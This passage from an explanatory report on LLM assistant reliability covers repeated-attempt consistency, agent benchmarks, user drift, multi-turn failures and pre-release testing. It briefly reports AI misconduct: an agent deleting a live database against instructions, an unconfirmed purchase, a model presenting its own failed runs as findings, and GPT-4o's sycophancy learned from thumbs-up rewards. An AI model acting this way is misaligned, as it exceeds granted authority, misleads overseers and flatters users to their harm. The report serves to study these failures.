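| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The models differ in how consistently they fail. GPT-6.2 Astra's score barely fell when it had to be right four times instead of once, so it must have failed mostly on the same few prompts every time. If its errors had been random, it would have scored about 0.978^16, or 70%, on the strict measure instead of 92.4%. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller and faster model, lost 14 points through repetition alone, and many of its errors appeared on some attempts at a prompt but not others. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from prompts a model never got right, and half from prompts it sometimes got right.

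Failure on one prompt only weakly predicted that a model would fail on others in the same family of similar prompts. Among the 12 best models, most families with any failure had failures on just one prompt. Different models also tended to fail on the same prompt. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models gave 78 wrong answers to that variant and 11 to the other three prompts combined.

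A language model that classified the wrong answers attributed 73% of them to visual perception, chiefly misjudged positions and miscounted objects, and a second model gave nearly the same share. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its strict score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. An assistant that reads only text is at less risk of such errors than one that reads customers' photographs of their bills.

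These scores don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model on their panel had failed. The easy questions they discarded may make up most of what people ask. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the prompts were complete, so nobody selected the prompts for those models' errors, but the prompts still concentrate on known weak spots. The scores also don't show that people are more reliable than models. The best models beat the human raters on a single try, and no person had to answer all four prompts correctly four times.

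### Long tasks and agents

The same multiplication applies inside a single task. Suppose an agent has to complete 50 steps, one wrong step spoils the result, and each step succeeds 99% of the time regardless of the others. The whole task then succeeds with probability 0.99^50, or about 61%. A three-step demonstration would succeed about 97% of the time. To reach 95% over 50 steps, the agent would need to get about 99.9% of steps right.

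Real agents can do better than this. An agent that notices and repairs half of its errors has an effective success rate of 99.5% per step and completes 78% of the tasks. More tasks also succeed when the errors cluster in a few difficult ones. The formula shows roughly how fast small error rates add up, but a developer still has to measure how often whole tasks succeed.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, made such measurements for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant that browses the web and handles files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and the study used only the 26 of its 50 tasks with no known errors in the task or its marking. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The researchers also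 tried five paraphrases of each task, made the agents' tools fail with 20% probability, and changed the format of the data the tools returned.

Their measure of outcome consistency separates variation from accuracy. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives

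1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²,

which they averaged over all tasks. Imagine two agents that are both 60% accurate. One always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest, so its consistency is 1. The other has a 60% chance on every task, and its consistency is 0.04. Over five attempts, pass@5 and pass^5 are both 60% for the consistent agent. For the other they are 99% and 8%.

| Dimension | What it covers | How newer models compare with older ones |
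|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether outcomes, actions and costs stay the same over repeated runs | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy survives paraphrases, tool failures and changed formats | Most models cope well with failures and formats; paraphrases still cause trouble, with modest gains |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | Calibration clearly better; discrimination better on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
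| Safety | Whether the agent breaks rules, and how serious the consequences are | Clearly fewer violations |

An agent is well calibrated if, when it reports 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. Discrimination means that its confidence is higher when it is right than when it is wrong. An agent can be well calibrated and still discriminate badly, for instance by reporting 80% for every task when it succeeds on 80% of them. Operators who want to use confidence to decide which cases to pass to a person need discrimination too.

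Rabanser and colleagues conclude that overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose much more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways of solving a task. On τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. The evidence is limited because twenty-six tasks is a small sample, a language model judged the violations, and each benchmark used only one way of connecting the models to their tools. The newest models in *Humanity's First Exam* are also several months newer than any in this study.

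Two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways, and one that keeps failing on the same identifiable tasks is easier to repair and to use safely. Building more capable models would remove the need for separate work on reliability only if those models stopped making errors, since a model that always succeeded would also be perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this in their Appendix B, but argue that current agents are far from that point on realistic tasks. They expect this to last because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve.

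*Humanity's First Exam* gives the objection some support. On its short questions, the models that were most accurate on one try were, with few exceptions, also the most reliable on the strict measure. On the longer tasks that Rabanser and colleagues tested, consistency improved much less as accuracy rose. A company with a question-answering assistant can therefore expect a more capable model to provide much of the reliability it needs. A company that plans to let an agent issue refunds in twenty steps should test the same refund many times rather than rely on one success.

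## What happens when the users, their requests or the service change?

A billing assistant that answers today's requests reliably can still do worse in six months. The company may gain customers who want different things, existing customers may change how they write, or the supplier may replace the model.

### New users and later prompts

Seegmiller and Preum studied changes in users and their requests with WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations with OpenAI's models. People got free access in return for letting researchers use what they wrote, between April 2023 and May 2024. Seegmiller and Preum kept the first message and first reply from 479,000 English conversations and sorted them in three ways:

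- by time, into 12 periods of equal size, which they call months;
- by user, into eight groups that differ in how early people started and how many prompts they sent per day;
- by place, into nine cities and regions, such as Tokyo, Paris and California.

Each test imitates a company that trains a model on messages from its current users and then gets different users. The researchers took three open models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters and trained a separate copy of each on each of 27 slices of the data, such as prompts from Tokyo, which produced 81 models. Each model then answered 100 prompts from another slice, such as California. A second copy of the same base model, trained on other prompts from California, answered the same 100. GPT-4o read both replies to each prompt and chose the better one or declared a tie. The researchers tested 192 such pairings of slices.

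Several scores, including one called MAUVE, measured how much two slices differ. A model first turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that similar prompts get similar lists. The method then sorts these lists into clusters and compares how much of each slice falls into each cluster. The score drops if either slice is full of prompts that are rare in the other. A score near 1 means the two slices contain much the same mix of prompts, and a score near 0 means they hardly overlap. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96 against each other.

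| What differs | MAUVE | Lost to the rival | Beat the rival | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Seegmiller and Preum summarise these results as a "73% average loss", meaning the average share of comparisons that a model lost to its rival. It doesn't mean that accuracy fell by 73% or that 73% of the replies were wrong. A usable reply loses if the other one is slightly better, and GPT-4o compared them without an answer key.

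In the tests across time, the disadvantage was small, although it tended to grow with the gap between training and use. It was small partly because the two models being compared had training months in common. All the training sets were the same size (10,000 examples, or 5,000 in the tests across places), but the comparison model learned from every month up to and including the test month. For a test on month 5, it drew on months 0 to 5, while the model trained on earlier data might have drawn on months 0 to 2. About half of the comparison model's examples then came from the same months as the other model's.

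The losses between user groups and places are harder to interpret. The study compared the models on both slices in every pair, and the model trained on the matching slice nearly always won, so better training examples in one slice can't account for the result. The study does not explain why this happened even though both models had the same base and had learned from replies by OpenAI's models, and the user groups differed less than the months did by the MAUVE score.

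One possible reason, suggested by the sample prompts, is that a few prolific people wrote much of a slice. Two of the prompts from Pennsylvania ask for scripts about college sports teams, and one heavy user's template turned up several times in a small sample. If a few people did write much of the slice, the rival had already been trained on their other prompts, and its advantage would come from their habits and have little to do with Pennsylvania.

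The results matter most to a company that trains a small model on its own customers' messages. Doubling the size from 7 to 14 billion parameters did not reduce the losses, but the study tested no model close in size to the leading commercial ones. It also compared only models with extra training on one slice or another. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used a model without adjusting its weights, so they have no such training to go out of date. Their written instructions may still suit the first customers better than later ones.

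Seegmiller and Preum also read 30 pairs of prompts for each kind of change. Early prompts tended to be short and casual, such as a request for sentences containing the word "impartial". Later ones were longer and often specified the structure and format of the answer. The sample is small, and they chose pairs to show the contrast. If the pattern holds generally, a demonstration made of short questions becomes less representative of real requests as customers learn what they can ask for.

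### Rare tasks and improbable answers

A difference between two sets of prompts doesn't explain why a model fails on a particular prompt. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) looked for an explanation in how models learn. A model trained to predict the next word of Internet text gets far more practice with common text than with rare text, so they predicted that it would do worse on rare tasks and on tasks with improbable answers, even when a fixed rule determines the answer and probability should be irrelevant.

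One of their tests used a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in Internet text than a shift of 12, though the rule is no more complicated. GPT-4 correctly decoded a message with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 incorrectly decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

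GPT-4's accuracy depended on how probable the correct answer was, even when the task stayed the same. It decoded 51% of the messages when the hidden text was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was unlikely. When it reversed a list of words, it got 97% right if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it was not. The probability of the input had a weaker effect.

These errors are hard for users to notice because the wrong answer is often more ordinary than the right one. By the same logic, a billing assistant might attribute a high bill to an expired discount, a common cause, when the real cause is a rare fault in the meter for roaming data. McCoy and colleagues did not test such a case, and an assistant with access to the account data has more information to work with than a model decoding a cipher.

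The same team repeated part of this work with OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering (*When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). The gap between common and rare tasks almost disappeared at first. The model scored 100% when it formed acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when it used the second letters. But the gap returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. Its accuracy on the cipher also still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

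A prompt can sometimes help with rare versions of a task. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested automatically written instructions on shift ciphers and found the largest improvements on the less common shifts, possibly because the instructions explained what to do when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet. Llama 3.1 405B improved noticeably, but GPT-4o got worse.

Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 short programming problems for *EsoLang-Bench* and asked five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to solve them in several languages. The best models solved all 80 in Python, but in five obscure languages no model solved more than 11.2%, even with error messages and several chances to correct its program. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the scores by less than one percentage point on average. GitHub has about 685,000 projects labeled Python and 86 labeled Befunge-98,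 the obscure language with the best result.

These languages differ from common ones in more than rarity, because their inventors made them awkward on purpose. A Befunge-98 program, for instance, runs in several directions across a grid of characters. The cipher experiment is clearer evidence that rarity itself hurts performance, because its common and rare versions are almost equally complicated.

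The same model can also do far better with different software around it. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave the same problems in four of the five languages to agents that could edit files, run their programs any number of times, and submit up to three solutions. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems. In the two most difficult languages, it often wrote a Python program to generate the code instead of writing it directly, then tested the result.

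Not every agent could do this. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 87% of the problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 25% and Kimi K2.5 solved 11%. Telling the weaker agents about the strategy barely helped, but giving them ready-made Python functions sometimes helped a lot. In a language called Brainfuck, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 of the 80 problems with written advice and 64 with the functions. Haiku went from 4 to 7.

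A stronger model does not remove the effect of rarity by itself, but a capable model with the right tools can sometimes turn a rare task into a common one. For an unusual tariff, the billing company could have ordinary software calculate the charge and the assistant only explain it. The assistant would then not need to know a formula that hardly appears in its training text. This works best where a program can check the result, which was possible in these experiments but is not possible for a reply to a customer's complaint.

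### Requests that arrive in pieces

Customers often leave out something important at first. One might ask, "Why is my bill so high?", then add that she was abroad for a week, and only later mention that she means her daughter's phone. The assistant may have offered two explanations by then.

*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. The researchers took complete instructions for six kinds of task, such as writing code, querying a database and solving school mathematics problems, and divided each into smaller pieces. One problem is to calculate the profit on a house from its purchase price, the cost of repairs and the rise in value. In the divided version, a simulated user, played by GPT-4o-mini, first asks about the profit and then supplies one fact per message. The researchers tested fifteen models in a total of more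 than 200,000 conversations.

On average, the models scored 39% lower than they did with the complete instruction. GPT-4.1 fell from 91.7 to 70.7 points out of 100 on mathematics, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 95.4 to 33.3 on calling the right software functions. When the models received all the pieces as a list in a single message, they kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The scoring favoured the conversations, because a model could answer after every message and got credit for its best attempt.

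Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times and compared the best and worst runs. The score near the top of the range fell by 16%, but the gap between the top and bottom more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models could still do most of the tasks, but their success depended much more on chance. Setting the temperature to zero still left a gap of about 30 points, since a small early difference can change the rest of the conversation.

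Laban and colleagues attribute this to models answering too soon. A model fills the gaps in an incomplete request with assumptions, writes a full answer, and then builds on that answer when new facts arrive. In the billing case, the assistant might first give an expired discount as the cause. When the customer mentions her trip, it adds roaming charges to the explanation without checking whether the discount was relevant. The two reasoning models did no better than the others. Their replies were about a third longer on average, and longer replies tend to contain more assumptions.

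Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. They replayed finished conversations with the user's messages unchanged but replaced the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". If those replies were causing the trouble, the final answer should improve. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. This gain was small compared with the loss from dividing the request, which ranged from 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.224 for Qwen3-14B among the five models tested.

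The average combines large effects in opposite directions. Removing the earlier replies raised the score by 0.223 on function calls and lowered it by 0.133 on code, perhaps because earlier code often contains useful work. In a selected group of 237 conversations that had gone badly, replacing one reply improved the outcome in 64%. Some of those conversations would have improved without the edit, because a second run can differ from the first even at temperature zero. When Li and colleagues compared edited and unedited reruns for one model, the edit still helped, but by less. A model's own earlier replies are therefore one cause of failure, but deleting them all is a poor general remedy.

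*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem more to the conversation than to the model. The simulated user never objects when the model assumes something wrong, so the model may reasonably take silence as agreement. The researchers reproduced the effect on GPT-5.2, whose average score on four tasks fell from about 91% to 48.5%. Adding a second model that rewrites the whole conversation as one complete request, using guidelines drawn from earlier failures, raised the score to 72.6%.

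Liu and colleagues make a fair point about the silent user, since a real customer would often reply, "No, that's not my phone." But they also argue that better training or larger models alone can't solve the problem, because the conversation lacks the information needed to infer what the user wants. Missing information explains a wrong guess after the first message. It is a less convincing explanation for a wrong final answer, because the user has supplied every requirement by then, and the rewriting model recovered many of them.

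Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, give a further reason to doubt it. They trained models to respond to a request split across several messages as the same model would respond to the complete request in one message. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. Newer commercial models have also improved, but only slightly. Laban's team retested models from GPT-5 onward and found that splitting a request lowered accuracy by an average of 33%, compared with 39% in earlier tests, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (2026). On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%.

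The three studies that measured the loss on newer models differ in their tasks and scoring, so their figures do not form a trend. For example, Li and colleagues graded only the final answer, while Laban's original study credited the best answer along the way. The studies also relied on simulated users. Laban suspects that real losses could be larger, because people change their minds, whereas the simulated user only adds details. Real customers also correct mistakes, which could make the losses smaller. Telling which effect is stronger would require conversations with actual customers.

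A developer can reduce the problem without a better model. In Laban and colleagues' tests, repeating all the user's earlier messages at every turn recovered 15% to 20% of performance, while a warning in the system prompt that the request might be incomplete added only about 1%. They advise users to ask for a summary of all their requests and start a new conversation with it. The billing assistant could do this itself by restating the problem and asking the customer to confirm it before giving an explanation. Telling the model where it made a mistake may also help. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites research in which models struggled to correct themselves unaided but often fixed an error when told where it was.

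### The same requests, a different service

A customer can also get a worse answer because someone has changed the software. Vinay describes several ways this happens. A supplier updates a model, and answers that used to be right become wrong. An operator trying to save money sends some requests to a weaker model, shortens long conversations, or reuses stored answers too freely. An outside tool starts returning data in a new format. Such changes may trigger no alarm, and Vinay expects users to notice the decline in quality long before monitoring detects it. Vinay classifies possible faults but does not measure how common each one is.

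The experiments with rare programming languages show how badly a routine test can underestimate the effect of such a change. On SWE-Bench Verified, a standard test of repairing Python software, GPT-5.4 scores 78.2% and GPT-5.4 mini scores 73.0%. An operator might accept a loss of five points for a cheaper model. But when Sharma and colleagues gave both models the problems in Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 solved 98.8% and GPT-5.4 mini solved 6.3%. The smaller model also ran with a lower setting for reasoning effort, as it might in a service trying to cut costs. If the billing company made a similar substitution, its twenty routine questions might show almost no difference, while customers with unusual contracts noticed it immediately.

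A change in the instructions can have just as large an effect. When Sharma and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to write Brainfuck directly instead of using another language to generate it, the number of problems it solved fell from 79 to 29 out of 80. Claude Opus 4.6's total fell from 64 to 27. The models, problems and tests stayed the same. A company could cause a similar drop by accident, for instance by adding a security rule that also prevents the assistant from using the calculator it depends on.

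Some changes improve the average and still make many individual answers worse. The experiment by Li and colleagues provides an example, because replacing the model's earlier replies amounts to a change in the service while the users' messages stay fixed. Among 1,924 conversations with a clear right or wrong outcome, 1,329 succeeded originally. After the change, 303 of the failures became successes and 195 of the successes became failures. The success rate rose from

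1,329 / 1,924 = 69.1% to (1,329 + 303 − 195) / 1,924 = 74.7%.

A dashboard would show an improvement of almost six percentage points, even though about one conversation in ten had gone from right to wrong. Some of those reversals must be ordinary variation between runs, and the same may be true after a real update. The new failures can still be expensive for a company if they occur on requests that its staff no longer check because the assistant always used to get them right.

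Updates also make it harder to compare the old service with the new one. Laban and colleagues warn that suppliers retire old models, so nobody will be able to repeat their exact experiments. A company that rents its model has the same problem. Once the old version is gone, the company can't use its old accuracy figure alone to find out which answers changed. It needs to save the old answers or run both versions on the same requests before the switch.

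Documents go out of date even if nobody touches the software. When the phone company cuts its refund period to 30 days, it has to replace the old policy in the document store and delete any stored answers based on it. If it replaces only the policy, the assistant may give the right deadline to a customer who words the question in a new way and the old deadline to one who uses the most common wording, which is also the wording a tester is most likely to try.

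Rerunning a fixed set of old requests can help separate these causes. If the answers get worse and the correct answers have not changed, the fault is probably in the service. If the old requests still get good answers but customers are getting more wrong ones, the company should look at who is writing and what they now ask. The company has to run each request several times, since a single different answer may be chance. It also has to update the expected answers whenever a policy changes, or an assistant that correctly gives the new 30-day deadline will appear to have become worse.

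## Why do tests before release miss these failures?

Most companies test an assistant before they release it, but the test may have too few questions to predict how the assistant will perform after release. Adding questions won't help if the test leaves out the person who has to use the answer or measures the wrong thing. Rabanser and colleagues list three agents that looked capable in internal assessments but later failed: Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to, OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice.

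### Tests that leave out the user

Most tests give a model a complete question and grade its reply. In real use, a person decides what to tell the model and what to do with the answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured the difference in a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten cases, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They agreed on the right response to each, using a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain each case.

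Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of the cases, chose a level of care, and named the medical conditions that led to that choice. Three groups each used a different language model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before answering. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 responses.

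When the researchers gave the models the full text of the cases, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the level of care about as well as the people using models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the people using a model named one, then about 47% of the control group did.

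The transcripts show where the models' advantage disappeared.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full case | Named one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right level of care, given the full case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

In conversation, the models named a relevant condition about 69% of the time, 26 percentage points less often than when they had the full case. One reason is that people left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with an incomplete description of the symptoms. In seven of those, the user added more later.

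Participants lost at least another 34 points by leaving a relevant condition out of their final answer after the model had named it. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of the suggestions were right. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were right, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

Some of the fault lay with the models. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the model gave a British participant part of an American phone number and then the Australian emergency number.

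The measured gap between models and people is probably somewhat exaggerated. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant. This favours long lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. They also received a flat £2.25 for imagining an illness, and a real patient might try harder or panic. These problems affect the comparison with the control group less, because its members had the same cases, pay and scoring.

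Exam questions, a common kind of test, would not have predicted the result. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing questions. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded.

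The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played a patient without medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of 300 conversations, far more often than real people did. Their results were also a poor guide to which cases real people would find difficult. With GPT-4o, when the simulated patients did 30 points better on one case than another at choosing the level of care, real people did only about 10 points better. For naming conditions, the two groups' results were unrelated. The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, either all ten of them chose the right level of care or none did.

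The trial took place between August and October 2024, and later models have more medical knowledge. That may not help much, since the models in the trial could already solve most of the cases. A model that asked better questions and gave one clear recommendation might help more. Two later tests don't show whether newer models help users more, because they again left out the users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used 60 written cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models on questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes underestimated how urgent a case was and made major safety errors.

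Testing the billing assistant with a complete summary of each dispute would be the same kind of mistake. A real customer may not know that the date of her trip matters, and she may ignore the right explanation when it comes third in a list.

### Tests that grade what is easy to grade

Developers like tests that a computer can grade, since they can run thousands of them overnight. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, an agent receives a description of a problem in an open-source project and writes a change to the code. A computer then runs the project's tests to see whether the change works.

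The people who maintain software projects apply a higher standard than passing automated tests. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 changes written by AI, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) finds that maintainers would reject roughly half of the pull requests (PRs, or proposed changes) that pass the tests. Many of the rejected changes passed without fixing the underlying problem, so the maintainers were objecting to more than style. The share they rejected ranged from half to two-thirds depending on the model, according to LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human*.

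Maintainers also disagree with one another and sometimes reject good work, so METR had them review human-written changes too and adjusted the agents' score by the human acceptance rate. In an invented example, if maintainers accepted 70% of the human changes that their projects had already adopted and 35% of the agents' changes, the agents' adjusted score would be 35/70, or 50%. METR also cautions that the agents, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human developer would. The study is therefore better evidence of how to interpret the score than of what agents could achieve with feedback.

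METR's *Research update towards reconciling slowdown with time horizons* (2025) suggested that automatic marking might explain why developers in METR's randomised trial worked more slowly with AI tools, even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do test tasks that took people about an hour. If models are much better at work that a computer can check, scores on such work will overstate how useful they are for other work.

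Epoch AI, a research group, has compared the two kinds of marking on its own work. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. For a separate study, its staff gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, planning research and writing short articles, and marked the results by the standards they apply to each other's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the requirements, although GPT-6 Astra was ahead on the index at the time.

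A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found the opposite mismatch. The two models led the index and were roughly tied on it, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the staff tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. A company comparing only their index scores would have had no reason to prefer either. None of the six models tested met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

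A score of 65% can overstate how much of the job is finished. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. An automated check that looked only at whether the experiment had run and produced a report would have passed this work. Using another model to grade the work may not help, because the models in the November study preferred their own output to better human work.

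Eleven tasks from one organisation are a small sample, and the 17-point gap might shrink or grow with a different selection. Hong and colleagues also dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably, and Epoch now automates part of that work. The average therefore covers only work that is still difficult for models, and it would be higher with the chart task included.

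The Remote Labor Index applies a similar standard to a wider range of work, including architecture, animation and data analysis. People compare an agent's work on real freelance projects with a paid professional's and judge whether a client would accept it. When the index first appeared, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports newer results of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Agents are improving quickly by this measure, but they started from a far lower level than most benchmarks would suggest.

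An average success rate also hides how bad the failures are, since a badly formatted reply and a deleted database each count as one failure. Rabanser and colleagues therefore give each broken rule a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 and calculate

safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of a violation.

Even a safety score that accounts for the severity of harm can mislead. An agent that causes the worst kind of harm in 1% of its runs still scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. The paper therefore leaves safety out of its overall reliability score and advises treating any decline in safety as a separate problem.

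### Faulty tests and known answers

Sometimes the task or its answer key is wrong, which is why Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. Such errors can lower or raise a score. If the key requires a refund that the airline's rules forbid, an agent that follows the rules fails and one that grants the refund passes. If the key requires no change to a booking, an agent that gives up at once may pass. If correct work were marked wrong on all 24 tasks, a perfect agent would score 52%.

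Coding benchmarks have similar faults because nobody wrote the original material as an exam. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that the tasks come from open-source projects, where contributors often settle details in long discussions. The task description may leave out something that the tests require. The tests can also reject good solutions because their writers wanted to check only one particular change.

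Such errors matter more as models improve. Suppose that 5 of a benchmark's 100 tasks mark correct answers as wrong. If a model fails 40 tasks, the faulty ones explain at most an eighth of its failures. If a better model fails six, they may explain five of them, and a developer who tries to fix those failures will train the model to give wrong answers. In October 2026 Epoch published verdicts on several benchmarks. It verified one, found three flawed, and could not judge four others because they did not provide enough information (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

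A sound test can also lose its value through contamination, which happens when its questions and answers were in the model's training text. The model can then repeat an answer it could not have worked out. A developer can cause a milder form of this problem by training a model on many questions of the same type, which Hong and colleagues compare to teaching a student to the SAT, the American college entrance test. Bean and colleagues wrote new medical cases to make sure the models had not seen them.

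The billing company's twenty questions are unlikely to be in any training data, but a developer who puts the answers to failed questions in the system prompt contaminates the test in much the same way. The company needs a second set of questions that the developer does not see.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more elaborate release process than most companies, with many tests and a trial with real users, but it still released a GPT-4o update on 25 April that it had to begin withdrawing on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update as sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

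OpenAI's prepared tests of the new version generally looked good, including those of its behaviour. In a trial that compared it with the old version, a small number of users also seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before its release felt that its behaviour was slightly off, although they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in the release process measured it. The company chose the good results over the testers' impressions and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

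One cause was that OpenAI had begun training the model to produce replies that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Thumbs-up ratings were also one of the measures in the user trial, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to do well. A much larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely but still missed the problem.

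In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. That can't be the whole explanation, because three days of public use exposed the fault. Scale probably helped expose it, since 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If a model seriously harmed one user in 100,000 each week, it would harm 5,000 people a week among 500 million, but a week's trial with 10,000 users would have about a 90% chance of including no one who was harmed.

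Other harms take time to appear. If the billing assistant wrongly tells a customer that her refund is on its way, she will probably rate the conversation highly. She discovers the error a month later, when no money has arrived and the trial is over. The company would have to check its payment records later to connect the good rating with the failed refund.

### Testing with real users and real conversations

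OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planning an early trial phase for volunteers. It also said it would give more weight to testers' impressions and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics looked good. The new tests should catch sycophancy if it returns. Testers' impressions may be more useful for catching faults that nobody has thought to measure, although a company that delays a release every time a tester feels uneasy will have many false alarms.

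Bean and colleagues recommend testing with people before any public release in healthcare. The two cases show that what a test measures matters as much as whether it includes users. OpenAI's trial recorded whether people liked the model, and its results correctly indicated that they would at first. The medical trial compared people's decisions with answers that doctors had agreed on beforehand, so a pleasant conversation that led to the wrong decision counted as a failure.

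The billing company could run a similar trial. It would give each volunteer an account with a known fault, ask them to find out what went wrong and what to do about it, and compare their conclusions with the correct answers. A control group would use the company's ordinary website. Without a control group, the company might be pleased that 60% of people with the assistant reached the right conclusion, not knowing that 70% would have done so with the website alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, the trial would need about 350 people in each group. A trial that large is expensive, so the company could not repeat it for every small update.

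A cheaper way to test an update is to replay old conversations. The company picks 500 at random from last month, cuts each one off just before one of the assistant's replies, and has both the old and the new version write that reply. Staff then grade the replies without knowing which version wrote them. Because the messages came from real customers, developers don't have to imagine the spelling, languages and mix of problems that customers will use.

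Using the same conversations for both versions also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose both are right in 440 cases and both are wrong in 20. The new version alone is right in 25 cases (b), and the old version alone in 15 (c). The new version is then 10/500, or 2 percentage points, better. With n conversations, the standard error of this difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(40 − 0.2) / 500 = 1.3 points.

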